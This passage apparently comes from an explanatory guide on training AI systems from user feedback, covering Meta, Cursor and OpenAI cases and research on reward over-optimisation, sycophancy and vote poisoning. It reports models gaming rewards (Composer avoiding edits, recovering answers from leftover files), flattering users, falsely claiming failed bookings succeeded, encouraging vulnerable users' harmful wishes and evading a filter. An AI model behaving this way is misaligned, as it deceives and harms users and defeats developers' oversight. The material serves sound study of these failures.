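| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% with the lighter weight on hearts and 16% with the heavier one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between reward scores are meaningful. The differences are 0.07 and 0.25. If the gap were the same on every prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that annotators prefer the baseline's answer 52% and 56% of the time. So the loss of helpfulness was small with the lighter weight and noticeable with the heavier one.

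The chatbot learned to say goodbye because users often send a heart to end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart in the training data. After training, the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, it replied to a user's hello with a goodbye. The version trained with the heaviest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in reply to each of several unclear messages in a row.

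Answer length barely changed because the reward model didn't favour long answers, which the researchers had checked beforehand. The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The paper suggests that future work reward hearts only when an answer also passes a helpfulness threshold, so that a goodbye would score well only where the user expected the conversation to end.

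### How solid the 9.7% is

Each version in the live test answered at least a million prompts. At the reported rates, a million prompts would bring about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the middle version and 1,280 for the version with the heaviest weight. Han and colleagues calculate p-values of 0.034 for the middle version's 9.7% rise and about four in a billion for the heaviest-weight version's 28% rise.

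Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, but the experiment assigned users to versions, and one user sends many prompts. Correcting for this repeated use with a design effect of only 1.2 raises the first p-value from 0.034 to 0.053, above the usual 5% threshold. If each user sent ten prompts, a correlation of 0.02 between prompts from the same user would be enough to push the p-value over that threshold. The 28% result would stay below it even with a design effect of almost 9.

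The evidence that training on hearts produces more hearts is therefore good for the heavier weight but weak for the lighter one, which Han and colleagues recommend as the healthier balance.

### Accepted suggestions at Cursor

Cursor sells a code editor. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing Tab or ignores it and keeps typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. At that rate, it handles as many requests in eleven seconds as the invoicing company's assistant has conversations in a month.

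Wrong suggestions interrupt people, and sometimes the next edit is unpredictable, so the application has to withhold some suggestions. It can do this without training the model that writes the code. In 2022 an outside programmer found that GitHub Copilot used a small separate model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to train Tab itself not to produce bad suggestions.

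In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so a suggestion pays only if the chance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of further edits elsewhere in the file.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that needs examples from the current weights. Reactions to an older model's suggestions would give a misleading direction for the next update, so Cursor has to release each checkpoint to users before it can train the next one. A cycle took one and a half to two hours.

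The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer. For example, if programmers had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, rejections would have fallen from 700 to 487 for every 1,000 suggestions the old model made.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

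Composer is Cursor's model for longer jobs, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding environments, which *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail. Cursor then trains it further on live use. The cycle in Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, goes as follows:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current checkpoint.
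2. Software turns their reactions into rewards.
3. Training updates all the weights.
4. The new checkpoint takes a set of tests, including one built from the company's own coding sessions.
5. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases it and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours.

Live training can't replace the simulations. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that people won't use a bad model, so it would collect no feedback to learn from. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied part of the infrastructure, adds that a simulation can attempt one task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, whereas a live request allows only one attempt. If that attempt fails, a customer sees the failure.

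In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, live training increased the share of edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Responses also came 10.3% sooner. The announcement doesn't include sample sizes or margins of error. If the percentages are relative changes and 10% of follow-ups had been dissatisfied, live training would have lowered that share to 9.7%. Detecting a difference that small takes about 142,000 follow-ups per version. Cursor can easily collect that many, but the invoicing company would need at least several months.

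Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways Composer's training went wrong. The first involved tool calls, such as requests to read a file. Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid tool call. A failed task normally brought a negative reward, but one with an invalid call brought none, so training made Composer more likely to send invalid calls on tasks it was going to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

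The second concerned edits, which supplied part of the reward. Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, and it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. Asking is the right response to an ambiguous request, but nothing in the reward made Composer stop, and the share of replies with an edit began to fall steeply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

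Tab's reward is also zero when the model does nothing. This suits Tab because a programmer who is typing doesn't want a suggestion when the model can't guess the next edit. It would suit Composer less well, because a programmer who has asked Composer to fix a bug wants it fixed.

Even so, Cursor's researchers consider live training safer than simulation in one respect. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users need working code and won't tolerate cheating. Jackson and colleagues write that each attempt to cheat therefore "essentially becomes a bug report".

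Any company that keeps user conversations for training risks having them stolen. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that in autumn 2026 an attacker used a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks to copy records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had permission to use for training. The stolen sessions came from fewer than 0.05% of users. A few of the records contained passwords or access keys, which the attacker used to reach other company tools and eventually plant a malicious extension that up to 5,000 people may have received.

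### Votes at OpenAI

By April 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, most of whom used GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released several updates to that model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the reinforcement learning for each update combined several reward signals for qualities such as correctness and safety.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and others involved memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

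An invented example shows how this can happen without warning. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the votes score them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer leads by 0.90 to 0.82 when votes carry 20% of the weight, but the flattering answer leads by 0.84 to 0.80 when they carry 40%. The order reverses once votes carry more than one-third of the weight, so two changes that would each leave the honest answer ahead can together put it behind.

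GPT-4o may have learned from more than users' votes. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the model was also trained on users' choices between side-by-side responses, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices had not improved much on internal tests of science and reasoning.

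OpenAI's offline and A/B tests of the April update generally looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI tested several candidate versions on a small group of users. The users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it each day.

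The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was off because it flattered people and did too much to keep them talking. OpenAI writes that its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and worried more about tone and style, but three employees told the Times that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, so it had only a few people's doubts to weigh against favourable numbers. It released the update on April 24 and 25.

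### Three repairs to GPT-4o

Users began complaining almost immediately. The new version called people geniuses and told someone that their idea for a café serving soggy cereal had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

| Repair | How long it took | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Late on Sunday, April 27, the day OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving | Reduced much of the harm |
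| Return to earlier weights | About 24 hours from Monday, April 28 | Removed the update, but left a milder form of the problem |
| New model, GPT-5 | More than three months | Cut sycophancy by about 70% in OpenAI's early live tests |

OpenAI's first repair was to change the system prompt, which may also have been part of the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback. The earlier one included the instruction to "match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, some of the flattery came from an instruction that OpenAI could quickly delete, and some came from the weights. In its accounts, OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed.

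The rollback was quick because OpenAI still had the previous weights. It took a day because the company moved traffic gradually to avoid new faults. But the previous version, called GG inside the company, also had a sycophancy problem. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back no further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

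GG therefore remained the default. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases can't show how much any one update contributed. Altman and other leaders had been receiving odd emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, but nobody at the company was searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time.

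### What changed afterwards

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, it promised to change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testers, and letting some users try new versions early. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good.

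OpenAI reported results from the new tests when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 0.052 for sycophancy on fixed conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These are large improvements, though OpenAI designed the tests itself. GPT-5 was also a new model in many other ways, so the figures can't show which change to the training or release process was responsible.

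In October, OpenAI updated the default model again with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that answers falling short of its standards in conversations about distress became 65–80% less common. Outside psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice. It still missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This is a serious gap because the worst cases had occurred in long conversations.

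OpenAI continued to learn from live feedback. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router, which chooses which of several models answers each request. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include which answers people prefer, when they switch models, and measured correctness. The router can still choose the wrong model for a question, but training it can't make any of the models more flattering.

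Many users also disliked part of the fix because they found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon added touches such as "Good question". An announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI took account of people who missed GPT-4o's warmth. Fortune (2026) reports that users can now choose a friendly style and adjust the warmth. Steering is sensible here because users' tastes differ.

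OpenAI still faces the commercial pressure that favoured HH. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, Altman asked for "better use of user signals". Neither message shows that OpenAI repeated its mistake, but both make the blocking tests more important.

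### Whether live users expose cheating

Meta's experience weakens Cursor's argument. The version that said goodbye too often was live, and it received 28% more hearts than the baseline. Users may have found the goodbyes irritating, but irritated users simply don't send a heart, and 99.9% of messages don't get one anyway. The researchers found the problem by reading answers.

At OpenAI, users exposed the fault by complaining publicly within two days of the full release. The votes, preferences and return visits in the A/B test had all favoured the new version. People who enjoy an answer that praises them will vote for it and may come back for more. Users who see the same behaviour as a fault need a way to send complaints that the company will read.

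Cursor's examples only partly support the argument. Composer received no penalty for broken tool calls because Cursor had discarded the evidence, so unhappy users could not have corrected the behaviour through the reward. Monitoring revealed the fall in editing. Companies can also sometimes catch cheating in simulations without customers. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training in which a later model had to rebuild deleted features but sometimes recovered the answers from leftover files instead. AI monitoring tools helped the company find and diagnose this.

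Jackson and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the reward truly captures what users want, which is a demanding condition. When it holds, cheating is nearly impossible by definition, but in all three companies the trouble began where it failed. The argument is most convincing for code, because a program that doesn't work usually shows it and the programmer has a reason to care, while no similar test exposes flattery.

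### How close each signal was, and how soon faults appeared

| Product | Signal | What the signal can miss | How a fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tab | Accepting a suggestion | Code that the programmer later deletes | No fault reported |
| Composer | Edits that stay, dissatisfied replies | Work that the model avoids | Monitoring; for one fault, a fall in editing |
| Meta's chatbot | Hearts | Truth, usefulness, mild annoyance | Staff read answers |
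| ChatGPT | Votes, preferences, return visits | Whether praise or agreement does the person good | Public complaints within two days; milder faults took weeks or months |

Composer's signals were probably the closest to what people wanted. An edit that is still in the program later has survived some use, and users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting it. Jackson and colleagues expect this delay to grow as agents take on longer jobs, but the feedback should also become more informative because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. Tab's signal arrives in seconds but is less informative, because a programmer can accept a line and delete it a minute later.

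Hearts were a much weaker guide to what people want from an assistant, because they measured only whether a moment felt pleasant. OpenAI's votes captured more of what people want, since a thumbs-down often marks a real error. Return visits can mislead in the same direction as votes. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because loneliness may cause heavy use as well as result from it. But a company can't take frequent visits as proof that people are doing well.

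Releasing a new checkpoint every five hours helps only with faults that appear quickly. Five hours is long enough to see whether programmers undo an edit, but a company on that schedule would release hundreds of checkpoints before a user's dependence on a chatbot became visible.

Some faults can be predicted before training starts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimising a reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the original model's highest-scoring answers. Checking for over-representation should work for other habits too. Meta's data already showed signs of the problem with goodbyes. Before training on its users' votes, the invoicing company could have its reward model score a few thousand old answers, then compare the top tenth with the rest. If apologies, compliments or very short replies are much more common in the top tenth,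 training will probably produce more of them.

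## What goes wrong when ratings become the target

Meta, Cursor and OpenAI all trained models on feedback that had been a fair guide to quality, but it became a worse guide once the models were trained to score well on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. People rate the answers a model already writes, and training then pushes the model toward answers that would earn higher ratings. Some of these answers are better, but others only exploit mistakes in the ratings.

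Part of the problem is luck, because the highest-scoring answer is often one whose score is too high. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If software picks the highest-scoring of four answers, that answer's score will on average be 1.46 points above the mean, but its quality only 0.73 above. With 1,000 answers, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. Quality rises in both cases, but half of the apparent gain is error.

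The quality of answers can also fall. Suppose customers have rated answers with two to eight steps and preferred the longer ones. A reward model may learn that more steps are always better, which is nearly true of the rated answers. Training then produces answers with thirty steps, and the reward model's error goes uncorrected because it has no ratings for answers that long.

### Two curves for over-optimisation

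Measuring how far a model can be optimised for a score before quality falls takes far more human ratings than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of the labels. They then optimised answers against a smaller model's score and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

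They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which a fixed model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in the gold score was approximately

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n;
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before quality fell.

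Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The curves come from GPT-3 models, so their exact values are a poor guide to current models.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Rank all possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, while the best of n falls at rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

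KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. A model that always writes the same answer shows why, since choosing among identical copies changes nothing.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a company can't compare the two methods by KL divergence alone. At equal scores from the small reward model, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak in quality. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited the damage but did not give better answers at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

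### How much feedback supports how much training

A reward model trained on more feedback can withstand more optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. The invoicing company would need almost three months to collect even 2,000 votes.

More recent work gives a rule for larger datasets. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in quality can't exceed

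σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the spread in quality among the original model's answers, K the KL divergence that training may use, M the number of comparisons and p the share of compared answers that are relevant to a new request. Picking the best of four has K = 0.64, so it can raise quality by at most 1.13 standard deviations. With perfect scoring and normally distributed quality, it raises it by 1.03.

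Extra feedback brings diminishing returns because of the logarithm. If the gain grows as √(log M), going from 700 comparisons to 70,000 raises the best possible gain by only about 30%. The KL limit should also grow with log M. A tighter limit wastes some of the feedback, and a looser one mostly gives the model more room to exploit errors.

In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) fitted the best achievable gain much better than M or √M, but for the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues also used a gold model in place of people, and selected or reweighted existing answers without training a language model.

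New feedback can repair some of a reward model's errors. Under simplified assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that training in k stages, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the gain over the same total distance d. But the gold model in these experiments is right by definition, so they don't test for mistakes that people make every time they vote, which new votes can't correct.

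### Higher ratings for flattery

Raters can make the mistake of favouring an answer because it agrees with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 assess 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer a person had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

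Researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception over a plain correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the false answer 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each false answer from 4,096 attempts. Optimising ordinary answers against the Claude 2 reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

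In later experiments, people rated whole conversations. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. Those who got the flattering version rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher than the others did, but they were 10% less willing to repair the conflict.

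The other version was told to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so this experiment compared automatic approval with automatic disapproval. People might have liked a balanced adviser just as much as the approving one. A companion experiment partly avoids this problem because its 804 participants read about disputes in which other people had judged the user to be wrong. It found the same 9% and 13% differences. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the research in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

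People also choose flattery when a neutral version is available. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging systems. When they were asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, against 33% expected by chance. Those who chose the challenging system were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice, so people may want different systems for company and for advice.

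*Who's in Charge?* also found this pattern in real votes. Claude conversations that could disempower users, in ways they might later regret, had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The voters were self-selected, and the result may also reflect some users' lasting wish to let someone else decide.

### A weaker preference in ordinary training data

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) questions whether human preferences generally teach models to flatter. The researchers used an LLM judge to assess how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The gap in the table is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

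| Dataset | Who chose the answers | Gap, all claims | Gap, false moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors judging answers to their own requests | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable, because the user was right. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where visitors strongly favoured agreement with false moral and personal claims. This may be because people find it harder to reward a correction when they were the ones who were wrong. The datasets also contain different requests and answers, so comparing them can't prove this. Still, the invoicing company has a reason to prefer its specialists' grades to customers' votes whenever the assistant has to correct someone.

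A small average preference can matter after a lot of optimisation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on an LLM judge's scores rather than on the human preferences. The judge's rubrics, written by another model, rewarded values such as supportiveness. The "social harmony" rubric rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

After 10 training steps, models trained to show these values scored 0.34 points higher on inappropriate agreement than models trained to show the opposite. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect; randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Replacing human raters with an AI judge therefore doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to flatter, so the company has reason to check whether its rubric encourages it.

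### Why dashboards share the problem

Flattery can mislead a company even if it never trains a model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with three different system prompts and with none. They measured how often each version ended with the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions and rated it on five-point scales.

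| System prompt | Right answers under pressure | Satisfaction compared with the accuracy prompt | Respect compared with the accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | n/a | n/a |
| None | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
| Be supportive | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| Agree with the user | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

A company that chose among these prompts by user satisfaction ratings would reject the one that produced the most accurate answers. The ratings may partly reflect tone, because the prompts changed the model's warmth as well as its readiness to disagree. The accuracy scores and the ratings also come from different tasks, so the study doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. A prompt that kept the answers accurate but made the tone friendlier might do well on both.

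The effect can look like progress. Suppose that in 5% of the support assistant's conversations the user has a mistaken belief, perhaps about a tax rate. If 60% of these users approve when the assistant corrects them and 90% approve when it agrees, a version that always agrees will raise overall approval by 1.5 percentage points while giving wrong advice in 2,500 conversations a month.

Adjusting for who votes can't fix this, because the dashboard would show the same rise if every user voted. The company should have specialists grade these conversations separately and check the facts.

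### Training again and again on votes

The experiments by Williams and colleagues show how far a model might go if training rewards this kind of approval repeatedly. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. The researchers trained the model on the votes with KTO, collected new conversations from the trained model and trained it again, until the ratings stopped rising. They used four settings:

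| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the risks |
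| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such answers. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice, while a vulnerable minority still rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from what they wrote about themselves. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

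This kind of targeting is hard to see in average results. If 2% of users were vulnerable, a random sample of 400 conversations would include about eight of theirs, and those users would often have voted them up. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed after training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, because the test questions did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

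Williams and colleagues tried two defences, one of which was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. In some runs, this made up 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting, it barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. The filter often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. However, the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather, and the filter missed much of this subtler behaviour. In the therapy and political settings, the model became harmful even though the filter had removed most of the clearly harmful examples, apparently because the borderline ones still pushed it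 towards harmful behaviour.

### The objection that the users were simulated

Simulated users may reward things that real people wouldn't. Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of real users to vote this way, and the 2% experiment supports this. They add that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be very expensive and possibly unethical. They also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback taught models to mislead real annotators about whether an answer was correct.

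The reply shows convincingly what training can do, but not how often this would happen. Simulated users voted far more regularly than real ones, and the vulnerable ones consistently rewarded harm. At the invoicing company, 2% of a month's votes is 14, probably too few for a model to learn such a specific pattern. A large developer doesn't have the protection of such small numbers. If 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had each voted once, 2% of those votes would have been 100,000.

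The settings also differ in how realistic they are. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic because the harmful action always turned out well for the user in the short term. The booking setting only needs users who can't see whether a tool has worked; they don't have to be vulnerable. A support assistant could get thumbs-ups the same way, by reporting that it had opened a ticket when the ticketing tool had failed. The company can catch this without an AI judge by using ordinary code to compare each action the assistant reports with the tool's log.

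### False facts through votes

Some users may vote dishonestly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) shows that votes from one ordinary user, with no access to the training system, can change what a trained model states as fact. The model repeated the false information in contexts unlike those in which the user had voted. Votes could also make it write less secure code. General test scores hardly moved, so a routine check before release would probably have missed the change.

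The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters. In one set of tests, malicious examples made up a tenth of the training data, far more than one person could contribute at a large developer. Hillel and colleagues respond that earlier research on poisoned training data found that the number of bad examples matters more than their share. Their tests don't show whether this is true for votes at the scale of a leading lab.

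One person can distort a small company's ratings more easily. If the company gets 700 genuine votes a month, fewer than 80 more from one person would make up a tenth of the total. A limit of five votes a month per user would keep any one account below 1%, and a limit per paying customer would make it harder to get around the rule with extra accounts.

Hillel and colleagues also call for audits of feedback. Before releasing a new checkpoint, the invoicing company could ask the old and new models the same few hundred questions about prices, tax rates and product features. If an answer changed without a good reason, staff could look for the votes responsible, provided the log records who cast them. They could then remove those votes and retrain from the earlier checkpoint. None of these defences would prevent flattery, because many honest people vote for it.

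### How far a fixed model escapes

A company can make ratings a target without changing any weights, but choosing between prompts optimizes for ratings much less strongly than training does. Suppose the invoicing company tries 20 system prompts and keeps the one with the best votes. Picking one of 20 options uses at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits of selection, where a bit is one choice between two equally likely options. Training on 700 votes could use up to 700 bits. The company also knows in advance that the result will be one of those 20 prompts, which a person can read.

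In practice, selection by votes would be even weaker. With 2,500 conversations per prompt in a month, each prompt would receive about 12 down-votes, so much of the winning prompt's lead would be due to luck, as in an automated search with few test conversations.

Using only a few bits of feedback limits how closely a company can fit its product to the errors in its ratings, but it doesn't limit the harm from choosing a bad option. Choosing among Naveed and Fain's four versions takes only two bits, and choosing by satisfaction would have ruled out the most accurate one. Someone should therefore read every candidate prompt and reject those that tell the assistant to avoid disagreement.

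Picking the best of four answers with a reward model also applies little pressure, with a KL divergence of at most 0.64 nats, though it affects every answer. Automated prompt search applies more, since a search through 1,000 prompts can use about 10 bits of selection. The model that rewrites the prompts may also read users' comments.

Comments carry much more information than votes. If each word in a 20-word comment were one of eight equally likely words, the comment would carry 60 bits. That is useful when the comment explains a real fault, but a comment can also contain a false tax rate or an instruction to send customers to a fraudulent website. Training might need hundreds of votes, but a single comment takes effect once it is copied into the shared prompt, so the staff who approve shared notes should check its facts and write the correction in their own words.

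A personal memory limits most false notes to one customer, but it can increase flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 fixed models a one-paragraph profile of a user just before the user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The users were synthetic and the researchers wrote the questions to invite agreement, so the increase in ordinary use may be smaller.

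Feedback could strengthen this effect over time. Williams and colleagues suggest that users of a product with memory could teach it, even by accident, to behave harmfully only with them. If a customer complains about every correction, the product might eventually store a note that they dislike disagreement.

The invoicing company can reduce the risk by limiting what it stores and when the assistant sees it. For example, a note that a customer wants amounts in euros is useful for drafting invoices, but a note that the customer believes they are exempt from sales tax should stay out of the prompt when they ask which rate applies. To find other notes that bias its answers, the company could ask the assistant the same tax questions with and without each customer's notes, then have a specialist check any answers that differ.

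## Choosing between adjusting the application and training the model

In studies that compared prompt rewriting with model training on the same tasks, prompt rewriting usually performed better. Software could score the answers to all of those tasks, so the results settle only part of the invoicing company's choice.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA, their prompt-rewriting method, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Both methods started from the small open model Qwen3 8B. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. The researchers used GRPO to train a LoRA adapter for 500 steps, with four questions per step and 12 answers per question, for a total of 24,000 runs per task.

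| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer: finding the evidence for a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA: using an outside model without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench: following precise rules about the output | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
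| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA scores 6 points higher than GRPO on average. The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. GEPA kept searching after that, but all six of its searches together still took slightly fewer runs than training once with GRPO.

HotpotQA and HoVer account for more than 90% of GEPA's total lead over GRPO. On the other four tasks, GEPA is ahead by an average of less than one point, and its lead on LiveBench-Math is about one question. GRPO won clearly only on AIME, with 57 correct answers to GEPA's 48, but the test had just 30 problems, each asked five times.

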